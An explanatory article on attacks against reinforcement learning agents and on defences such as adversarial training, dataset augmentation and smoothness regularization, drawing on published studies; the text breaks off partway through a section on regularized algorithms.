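# Robust training of reinforcement learning agents: adversarial regularization, dataset augmentation and their limits as a defence

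## How a trained agent can be attacked, and what a defence can aim for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and engineers now apply the method to walking robots, driving and power grids. Robust training is a family of methods for keeping an agent working when something interferes with it. The interference can be an accident, such as a drifting sensor, or the work of an attacker who has studied the agent and wants it to fail.

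An operator can also leave the agent unchanged and try to detect interference as it happens. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on each approach, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an agent computes and where an attacker can interfere.

### The agent and its task

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for the ANYmal, a four-legged robot that has to walk where it is told. The simpler controller makes a good running example. At every time step it reads 48 numbers: the commanded velocity (3), the body's tilt, given as the direction of gravity relative to the body (3), the velocity of the body (6), the positions and velocities of the joints (24), and the joint targets it last issued (12). A small neural network turns these into twelve new joint targets, which the motors then follow. The joint readings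 are nearly exact, but the robot estimates its tilt from a noisy inertial sensor, and the estimate can be well off.

The network is the robot's policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The robot's nominal performance is its return when nothing disturbs it.

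The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows policy $\pi$. The walking robot doesn't fit this model exactly, because its simpler controller receives no information about the ground ahead. When an agent gets only a partial or noisy observation of the state, the process is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

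When several robots search a tunnel together, each observes its own surroundings and picks its own action. Their combined actions change the state of the whole system, and they all receive the same reward. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) models this kind of cooperative team as a decentralised POMDP. The agents may train together with pooled information, but once deployed, each acts only on its own history of observations and actions. Because no agent has all the team's information, it is difficult for one to notice that a teammate is misbehaving.

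### Where an attacker can interfere

Any claim that an agent is secure depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants. An attacker can interfere at four points.

An attacker can target the agent's observations. Forging the robot's tilt reading changes only the numbers that reach the network, not the robot's body. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out that such a forgery affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's action. If the robot still places its foot in the same spot, the episode continues as it would have without the attack.

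An attacker can also change the agent's actions. For example, the policy picks a steering angle, but the wheels receive a slightly different one. In the more severe version that Kazari, Shereen and Dán study, the attacker replaces the action of one team member, the victim, at every step. They cite work in which attacks of this kind reduced a team's performance by up to 100%.

An attacker can also change the environment's dynamics, so that the same action has a different effect. A shove, a slippery floor or a heavier load can do this, and in a driving simulator the attacker might change the speed of the surrounding cars. Schott and colleagues also classify tampering with actions as an attack on the dynamics, because in both cases the agent finds that its actions no longer have their usual effects. However, an attacker has to break into the motor commands to alter an action, but needs only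 physical contact to shove the agent.

Finally, the attacker may control another agent through an adversarial policy, which makes that agent behave in ways that cause the victim to fail. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, adds two routes that exist only where agents communicate: altering messages in transit and sending harmful messages through a legitimate channel. Messages are part of what the receiver observes, so these attacks fall somewhere between forged observations and hostile behaviour.

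Real attacks can mix these. Shi and colleagues examined two controllers, the better of which had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. Its training already included random noise and disturbances (domain randomization). The attacker was itself a reinforcement learning policy, penalised for each step until the robot failed. It could distort the robot's estimate of its orientation, issue velocity commands of up to half a metre per second, and apply forces to the body. The researchers kept each intervention within what a robot might meet in the field. They also trained the attacker to vary its output smoothly, because an unconstrained attacker flips between extremes, unlike real sensor error. Sequences of small distortions could destabilise the robot even on flat ground. Tests on the physical robot left out the forces,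 which the researchers could control only in simulation.

Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker for causing falls and collisions rather than for lowering the robot's reward. A walking robot's reward mostly measures how well it tracks the commanded speed, so an attacker that minimises it may do no more than slow the robot down.

All of these attacks happen at deployment, after training has ended. An attacker can also poison the training data or rewards, as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, but that is a separate problem.

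### Finding a harmful perturbation within a budget

Suppose the attacker can change each number the network reads by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Random changes do little because they push the output in different directions and mostly cancel. The attacker needs a combination of small changes that all push the output the same way.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way of finding it for image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method. When a network trains, the computer works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation also gives how the error would change if each input changed slightly. The attacker takes that gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the error grow:

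$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct answer and $J$ the error. For a linear function, this is the most damaging change the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for it to work on them too, and that this explains why imperceptible changes do so much harm. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts its output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the budget per input stays the same.

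A typical game-playing network reads four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shift is about 28 times the average weight, even though no pixel changes by more than a thousandth of its range. For the walking robot's 48 readings, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a shift of about 0.05 times the average weight. By this argument, an attacker with so few inputs to alter would need a larger $\varepsilon$ or more time.

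To apply the method to a policy, the attacker needs a label for the correct action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the trained agent is good at its task, so they used the action it rates highest as the label, and the attack lowers the probability of that action. Deep Q-networks need a small adjustment because they estimate the return of each action and always take the top one. This hard choice gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker first converts the estimates into smooth probabilities. Continuous actions, such as joint targets, have no single label. The attacker can instead look for the input that moves the distribution of actions furthest from the original, an objective described by Schott and colleagues.

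One big step is a crude search. The method's purpose was speed, and it does not find the best perturbation, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) emphasises. Projected gradient descent, the stronger standard attack, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

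If a step leaves the box of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back inside. The attacker usually starts from several random points in the box to avoid getting stuck. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), repeated steps and random starts make the attack much more effective than a single step, especially against models trained to resist attacks.

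Huang and colleagues ran the single-step version on policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), each trained with three different algorithms. They kept the best-performing policies and averaged the score over ten episodes. In many cases a budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, deep Q-networks most of all. The damage was greater when the attacker could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In Pong, the most effective change was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

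The attacker in those tests had full access to the network, which is called the white-box setting. Huang and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who trains a separate policy for the same game, computes perturbations against it, and uses them on the target agent. These perturbations were less effective, but in most games they still lowered the score significantly, even when the attacker had used a different training algorithm from the target's.

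The smallest budget, a change of 0.001, disappears when the image is rounded to 8-bit colour, where one step is about 0.004, so an attacker would need access to the numbers after the camera has digitised the scene. The result is best read as a measure of how sensitive the networks were. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, but Schott and colleagues put a paper by Behzadan and Munir from the same year ahead of it. Attacks have since grown stronger. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several, including attacks learned through reinforcement learning and attacks that exploit the correlation between successive moments.

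### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along the trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. For example, a robot that misreads its tilt leans the wrong way. At the next step it is actually leaning, so it has fewer good moves and a smaller error can tip it over. A gradient attack on a single frame doesn't account for this, because it treats the agent as an image classifier, whose mistakes don't affect the next image.

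Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It is an ordinary MDP plus a set $B(s)$ for every state $s$, which contains the false states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. For the robot, $B(s)$ could be all sensor readings within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one, $\nu(s)\in B(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$, but the environment moves on from the true state. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst-case adversary satisfies

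$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Only the policy uses the false state $\hat s$, and everything else depends on the true state $s$. The adversary minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and this last term is where the effects of an attack compound. The adversary may therefore choose a false state that leads to a bad outcome later over one that produces the worst action now. A gradient attack on the current frame does not include this term.

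Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true worst-case value. This is practical when there are few states, but 48 continuous readings have too many possible values to enumerate, which is one reason to train attackers instead. The analysis also assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, so it doesn't seem to cover an attacker who remembers earlier steps and keeps the forgeries consistent with one another.

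Older frameworks do not cover this case. In a POMDP, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas the SA-MDP assumes the worst permitted error every time. A robust MDP models altered dynamics: it assumes the worst case over the transition probabilities, but the agent still sees the true state. In a Markov game, the opponent's actions change the true state, which makes it the natural model for hostile behaviour by other agents.

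A three-state example from the same paper shows that the best policy without an adversary can fail completely against one. That policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The adversary shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. The agent then picks the wrong action in every state and collects no reward. A policy that acts at random performs poorly without an adversary, but it still collects some reward under this attack because it ignores what it observes.

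Two theorems follow from the same kind of construction. The first is that an SA-MDP may have no deterministic policy that is at least as good as every random one, although an ordinary MDP always has one. The second is that there may be no policy that is best in every state, so a designer sometimes has to trade safety in one situation against safety in another. Zhang and colleagues do give a general upper limit on the loss, in terms of how much the policy's output changes within $B(s)$, and adversarial regularization is based on that limit.

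### Resilience and situational awareness

Most work on defence aims to harden the policy. The designer adds attacked experience to the training data, trains against an attacker, or penalises policies that react strongly to small changes. Schott and colleagues call adversarial training the most used defence against adversarial attacks. The goal is resilience, which means how much performance the system keeps under attack, whether or not anyone knows an attack is happening.

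Kazari and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adversarial training can mitigate attacks "to some extent" but gives no situational awareness. They repeated the objection in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), naming dataset augmentation and adversarial regularization. Situational awareness here means timely knowledge that an attack is under way and which agent it affects. (In AI safety, the term also has an unrelated meaning, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.) With timely knowledge of an attack, an operator can remove or replace the compromised agent, or the other agents can change their behaviour.

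This seems right as a description of what the two approaches deliver. Suppose a team normally scores 100 and, because of hardening, still scores 80 when one member is attacked. Someone watching the score can't tell whether an attack or difficult conditions lowered it. Hardening also can't protect a victim whose actions the attacker controls directly, because the attacker bypasses the trained policy, though the other agents can still learn to cope with a misbehaving teammate.

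Detection alone does not keep a robot from falling, because a person or another system must still respond to the alarm in time. Schott and colleagues note that detecting and discarding suspicious observations suits settings where an agent need not act on every observation, but a robot in mid-stride may not be able to wait. The argument is therefore mainly about how far hardening can be trusted before an operator also needs to know what is happening, rather than about which aim is worthwhile, and it depends on four points.

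Protection against unseen attacks is the most contested aim. Standen and colleagues report that adversarial training protects reinforcement learning agents narrowly, against the attack used in training. In a small example with the simpler robot controller, Shi and colleagues trained an attacker that could push the robot only forwards, backwards and to one side. They retrained the controller on those pushes, then tested it against a new attacker that could push to either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side missing from the retraining. They had left that side out deliberately, so the experiment shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is. Kazari and colleagues' detectors learn only from normal behaviour, so they need no list of attacks, but an attack that looks normal enough may still evade them.

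Defences can also have drawbacks. Shi and colleagues report that too many attacked episodes in training make the robot over-cautious, but Zhang and colleagues found that their robust policies did better in several environments even without an adversary. A detector leaves the policy unchanged but raises false alarms and adds computation. In the 2023 scheme, every agent keeps a predictor for each of its teammates, so a team of ten needs 90 predictors.

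*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes empirical defences from certified ones. A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance under every attack within a stated budget. Surviving only the attacks that researchers happened to try is much weaker evidence, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, cites earlier findings that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how it is tested. For a detector, the useful guarantee would instead limit how much damage an attacker can do without being detected.

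That leaves the informed attacker, who knows the defence and optimises against it. Someone who obtains a hardened network can compute fresh gradients on it or train a new attacker against it. If the defence is a detector, the attacker tries to lower the team's reward as far as possible while keeping every teammate's suspicion, on average, below its threshold. Kazari and colleagues tested their own detector against this kind of attacker in 2023, reasoning that a scheme which copes with an attacker who knows everything about it should cope with one who knows less.

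## Training on attacked experience

The most direct way to harden a policy is to attack it during training. A robot trained only with accurate sensors has never had to act on a false tilt reading, and has rarely had to recover from the lean that follows. Dataset augmentation adds such situations to the training data. Its proponents argue that by trying different actions in a disturbed situation and receiving the resulting rewards, an agent learns what to do when something similar happens again. Schott and colleagues compare this to inoculation. They also note that an agent trained only on unattacked episodes never visits some of the states an attack would push it into, so it may be vulnerable there.

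Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, describe augmentation as introducing one or more perturbations during training, so that agents learn under attack and in normal conditions at the same time. They contrast it with training the agent and an adversary jointly. Attacks computed from the policy's gradients are hard to classify, because they change whenever the policy does, even though no adversary is trained. Kazari and Dán count one such method, from 2017, as augmentation, while Schott and colleagues list it under co-training.

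### The procedure

A deep Q-network is the easiest case to follow. It keeps a replay buffer, a memory of past steps from which it learns in random batches. Augmentation then works like this:

1. Train the agent normally until its score levels off.
2. Run the current policy. At each step, with probability $p$, compute a perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$ and show the agent the altered observation.
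3. Let the agent act on what it sees. The environment moves on from the true state and pays the reward that the action really earned.
4. Store the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation in the buffer.
5. Draw a random batch from the buffer, update the network, and return to step 2.

The update shrinks the squared gap between the network's estimate and a target:

$$L=\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(\tilde s',a')-Q(\tilde s,a)\Big)^2$$

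Here $\tilde s$ and $\tilde s'$ are the current and next observations as the agent received them, altered or not, and $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady. If the agent moves its paddle up in response to an altered Pong frame and loses the point, its estimate for "up" on that frame falls. In image classification, an altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", but here the agent has to discover the right action by trial and error. If the attacker makes two situations that need different actions look identical, no single action is right for both, and the agent can't tell from the altered frame alone which situation it is in.

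According to Schott and colleagues, attacking a high share of training steps can make the agent overfit to the attack and neglect normal play, while attacking a low share puts little pressure on it to adapt. They suggest starting with a low share and raising it as the agent improves, with normal episodes in between so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned.

The budget $\varepsilon$ also matters. If it is too small, the agent learns nothing new from the altered observation, and if it is too large, the information the task depends on disappears. Short lists of sensor readings tolerate less change than images. A Pong frame can remain usable after a slight change to every pixel, but only three numbers describe the walking robot's tilt. Most researchers pick $\varepsilon$ by grid search, training repeatedly with different values. This takes a lot of computation and keeps the budget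 fixed while the agent changes.

The designer must also choose which attack to train on. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate. A single-step gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so the attack takes roughly three times as much as choosing an action. The designer must also decide which version of the policy to attack. Perturbations computed against the original policy lower the risk that training diverges, but the agent can learn to resist those particular perturbations and stay vulnerable to others. Recomputing them against the current policy keeps them harmful as the agent learns.

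### The first experiments

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, started with an agent that had reached the best possible score in Pong. Its network read a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels. They trained it with A3C, which uses no replay buffer because parallel copies of the agent update shared weights from fresh experience. During retraining they disturbed every frame, either with random noise or with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.001 or 0.005. Once the agent was playing well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with budgets of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

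The agent withstood certain levels of attack after retraining with a strong enough disturbance, including some attacks with a larger budget than it had trained on. Retraining on computed attacks seemed to work better than retraining on noise. Kos and Song tested only one game and one attack method, and they called these results preliminary. They warned that slower, optimization-based attacks might still succeed.

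The same paper found that the damage depends on when the attacks occur, which bears on the choice of $p$. Attacking every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little damage. Attacking only when the agent's value estimate was high, about 120 times per episode, did much more, because the agent was then close to scoring. Schott and colleagues suggest that this kind of timing could also help in training.

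Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, approached augmentation by studying whether an agent can recover when an attacker tampers with its training. They trained deep Q-networks on Breakout and Pong and began the attack, with a budget of 0.004, when training had nearly converged. When the attacker altered 20% or 40% of the observations, the score fell and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, the agents did not recover within the experiment.

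Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the replay buffer, which has to collect enough attacked steps before random batches represent them properly. Suppose the buffer starts with a million unattacked steps, each batch contains 32, and the attacker alters 20% of new observations. After 100,000 new steps, only 2% of the buffer is attacked experience, an average of less than one example per batch. Once new steps have replaced all the old ones, the average is above six. The failure when a high share of observations is altered may have a different cause. The target in each update depends on the network's estimate for the next observation, so when the attacker alters every observation, all the targets are computed from altered observations.

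The agents that recovered played almost as well as the originals when nobody attacked them. When every frame was attacked, agents trained with perturbations did better than agents trained without them, but still played poorly. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the result in 2020, reported that the score in Pong rose from −21 to −5. Scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21, so training had recovered 16 of a possible 42 points and the agent was still losing.

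It is unclear why Kos and Song's agent learned to play well with every frame attacked while Behzadan and Munir's did not. The algorithm may be one reason, since Behzadan and Munir used a deep Q-network, which Huang and colleagues had found more vulnerable than the algorithm Kos and Song used. Input size may also matter. A standard Atari network takes 28,224 numbers as input, 16 times as many as Kos and Song's, so by the linear argument the same budget can do about 16 times the damage.

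In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a more damaging attack, which raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimated return. Huang and colleagues' attack lowers the probability of the best action, which may only move the agent to its second choice. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack tries steps of random lengths along the gradient and keeps the one that leads to the worst action, according to the value network's estimate from the true state.

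They trained agents normally on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and making a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They then retrained each agent under attack, with attack budgets of 0.03 for the hopper and 0.05 for the half-cheetah. For comparison, they trained agents without attacks for the same number of steps.

They tested the agents under changed physics, such as a heavier cart, a longer pole or different friction. The retrained agents scored higher over a wide range of settings. For the hill-climbing car, most of the gain came when the engine was only just strong enough, because no agent could reach the top with a weaker engine and a stronger one made the task easy. The experiment gives good evidence that training on attacked experience can help with unfamiliar physics, but it did not measure how well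 the retrained agents resisted attacks on their observations.

Zhang and colleagues later found that in most environments, simply putting attacked states into the replay buffer either made training unstable or added little protection against strong attacks. They were presenting a competing method, but their finding is consistent with Behzadan and Munir's failures when a high share of the training experience was attacked.

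### Why random noise is a weak substitute

Noise would be a convenient replacement for computed attacks, since it needs no gradients. The trouble is that it rarely pushes an observation in a harmful direction. Let $g$ be the most harmful direction and $u$ a random one, both of length 1, in a space of $d$ inputs. The cosine of the angle between them is zero on average, and its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

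This follows because the squared components of $u$ add up to 1 and each has the same expected value, $1/d$. For Kos and Song's 1,764 pixels, the typical cosine is 1/42, so the random direction is nearly perpendicular to the harmful one, at about 88.6 degrees.

The gap is similar when the budget limits the change to each input. A gradient attack shifts the output of a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$ by $\varepsilon mn$. Independent uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ on each input typically shifts it by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3n}$.

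| Agent | Inputs | Typical angle between noise and harmful direction | Attack's effect relative to noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 60° | 3.5 times |
| Walking robot | 48 | 82° | 12 times |
| Kos and Song's Pong agent | 1,764 | 88.6° | 73 times |
| Standard Atari agent | 28,224 | 89.7° | 291 times |

By this estimate, noise needs an amplitude of about 0.07 to match an attack with a budget of 0.001 on Kos and Song's network. In their tests, the gradient attack succeeded at 0.001, while noise hardly affected the agent up to 0.02 and severely damaged its play at 0.05 and above. Their noise only brightened pixels, but the estimate is the same if the weights have mixed signs. A single linear unit is a very crude model of a policy, so the close match is partly luck, but the order of magnitude seems right.

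The estimate also suggests why retraining on noise helped at all. The noise had amplitudes of 0.05 and 0.1, which in this model correspond to attacks with budgets of roughly 0.0007 and 0.0014. Noise much larger than a small attack can apparently prepare an agent for it, but noise that large also hides more of the image.

Random search works much better with few inputs. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried an attack that draws random perturbations repeatedly and keeps the most damaging one. On the cart and the hill-climbing car, which have four and two inputs, it did more harm than the gradient attack of Huang and colleagues. This is partly because it was designed to cause bad actions rather than just different ones, but also because a few dozen draws cover most directions in two or four dimensions. With 1,764 inputs, only about one random direction in 75,000 has a cosine similarity above 0.1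 with the harmful direction.

### Domain randomization and image augmentation

Two other common techniques also disturb the training data, but for different purposes. Domain randomization varies simulator settings between episodes, such as the robot's mass, the floor's friction or the sensor noise. Engineers use it because they don't know the exact properties of the real robot, and a policy that works across many simulated versions has a better chance of working on the real one. Image augmentation crops, shifts or recolours the frames an agent learns from, so that the agent needs less experience and copes better with scenes that look unfamiliar. In their standard forms, both techniques make random changes rather than ones that target the policy's weaknesses.

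Shi and colleagues attacked two walking-robot controllers. The better one had been trained with domain randomization, but a learned attacker could still destabilise it. Randomization evidently left some weaknesses, though the experiment does not measure how many it had removed. Schott and colleagues similarly consider related methods, which add noise to rewards or actions during training, suitable for mild uncertainty but not usually for specific attacks.

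The closest evidence here on image augmentation is Kos and Song's retraining on noisy frames, which helped only when the noise was strong enough. Cropping or shifting an image can change it far more than an attack does, but there is no particular reason for that change to be in the harmful direction. This gives little reason to expect much protection from augmentation, though only a direct test could settle the question.

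EPOpt falls between randomization and attack. It runs a batch of episodes with randomly varied physics, then trains only on those with the lowest returns, so it finds weaknesses without using a gradient to search for them. Pattanaik and colleagues object that sampling becomes very difficult when many physical parameters can vary, which is the same problem that random noise has with many pixels.

### Learning only from the attacks in the data

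Augmentation is limited because each update corrects the policy only on observations the agent has received. The policy's behaviour on other observations depends on how the network generalizes. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) notes that these early defences showed some robustness but did not guarantee better performance under attack. Kazari and Dán describe the same risk in teams, where agents that train against variations of a single adversary can overfit to it and then fail to adapt to a different one. Measuring how often this happens requires tests against new attackers.

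To look for signs of the problem inside their network, Kos and Song altered one Pong frame by varying amounts, both in the direction of the attack and in a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped which action the policy chose at each point. The original policy's map was fragmented, with small changes in the frame switching the action back and forth. After retraining on noise or on attacks, the map seemed even more fragmented, although the agent had become harder to beat with the attack they tested.

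Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked a simpler learner, which builds its value estimates from smooth, bell-shaped functions instead of a deep network. It withstood the attacks better than the deep network did, even though it had no special training against them. The researchers suggested that the deep network's estimates were "jerky", so that a small change in the input could lead the agent to choose a bad action.

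## Regularizing a single agent's policy to be smooth

The resilience of Pattanaik and colleagues' smoother learner suggests that a designer could aim for smoothness directly. If small changes in an observation cannot change the action much, then no small attack can do much harm. Adversarial regularization trains for this by adding a penalty to the objective that grows with how far the worst small perturbation moves the policy's output.

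Unlike in dataset augmentation, the agent acts on true observations throughout training. The perturbations appear only in the penalty, which compares the policy's response to an altered observation with its response to the true one. The penalty pushes the agent to respond to a slightly wrong reading as it would to the true one, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error what to do in that case.

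### From a bound on the loss to a penalty

The theoretical basis is the limit on loss that Zhang and colleagues proved for the SA-MDP. It uses the total variation distance, which for a finite set of actions is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a policy brakes with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.7 on the forged one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.2. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no action in common have distance 1. The theorem is

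$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's value without an attack, $\tilde V_\pi$ is its value under the worst-case adversary, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats an attacked policy as a different policy. If the adversary shows the agent $\hat s$ whenever the true state is $s$, the agent behaves exactly like an unattacked agent whose policy in $s$ is $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$. The harm is then the difference in value between two policies that act similarly in every state, and earlier work on policy optimization had bounded that difference.

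A counting argument gives nearly the same result. Let $D$ be the largest distance on the right-hand side. Imagine an attacked run and an unattacked run side by side, with their random choices matched so that they pick different actions as rarely as possible. While the runs agree, they pass through the same states and earn the same rewards, and at each step they split with probability at most $D$. At worst, a split turns the highest possible reward into the lowest for ever after, which costs $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted chance of a split at every step gives a total loss of at most

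$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D\cdot\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

It doesn't matter how the attacker chooses the forgeries, so the argument also covers one who remembers earlier steps.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward, but two values can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound than this only if $D$ is below about 1%.

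It also limits only the loss relative to the policy's own nominal performance. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the policy that acts at random has $D=0$ and loses nothing under attack, but it is worth only 50, half as much as the best ordinary policy without an adversary. An agent trained only to reduce $D$ could simply ignore its sensors, so the designer adds the penalty to the usual training loss instead of replacing it:

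$$\min_\theta\;L_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_o\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\pi_\theta(o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{RL}$ is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss, $o$ is an observation from the training data, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that changes each reading by at most $\varepsilon$. $D$ can now be any suitable measure of distance between the policy's outputs. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the task and smoothness. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while a very high value makes the agent do much the same thing whatever it observes.

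The theorem takes a maximum over all states, but the penalty averages over the observations the agent has collected, so it doesn't directly protect states that never came up in training. Augmentation has the same limit, but the penalty is meant to cover the whole box of permitted perturbations around each collected observation instead of one altered example.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Computing the penalty requires solving a maximization problem for every observation in a batch. One way is to search with gradients, as an attacker would. A search that uses only gradients can't start from the true observation, because the distance is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. About ten steps were enough for walking tasks, and training didn't take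 ten times as long, because the physics simulation often took up most of the training time.

A gradient search can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse perturbation elsewhere in the box. Training then reduces an underestimate of the worst case, and an attacker with a better search may still find the worse perturbation.

Convex relaxation instead errs by overestimating the worst case. It replaces the exact behaviour of each non-linear unit with a larger, simpler region that contains it. The maximum over this region is easy to bound and can't be smaller than the true one, so reducing the bound limits how large the true worst case can be.

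Interval bound propagation is the version that needs the least computation. It starts with the range of each input, from $o-\varepsilon$ to $o+\varepsilon$, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's. If a unit has weights 2 and −1, and each of its two inputs can move by 0.1, its output can move by 0.3 in either direction.

The ranges become too wide because interval propagation does not track how units depend on each other. Suppose a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and two units both copy it. The difference between those units is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this grow from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues judged the method too loose for stable training and used a tighter relaxation that takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

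They also introduced the budget gradually. They trained their deep Q-networks for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raised $\varepsilon$ from zero to its target over the next 4 million, and kept it there for the last 500,000.

### The penalty in three learning algorithms

The right distance depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Zhang and colleagues worked it out for three common algorithms and added the prefix "SA", for "state-adversarial", to the algorithms' names.

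Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can change the policy. For continuous tasks, its network usually gives the mean $\mu(o)$ of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action. The total variation distance is awkward to compute here, so SA-PPO uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The total variation distance is never more than $\sqrt{KL/2}$, so a small divergence ensures a small distance. If the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each action component doesn't depend on the observation, the penalty for one observation is

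$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac12\sum_i\frac{\big(\mu_i(o+\delta)-\mu_i(o)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

For the walking robot, this is the largest shift in the twelve joint targets that a permitted sensor error can cause, relative to the policy's randomness.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) outputs a single action with no randomness. The total variation distance between two such policies is 1 whenever their actions differ at all, so the theorem is useless as it stands. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider adding a little normal noise to each action. The total variation distance between the resulting distributions is roughly proportional to the distance between the original actions, which SA-DDPG penalises.

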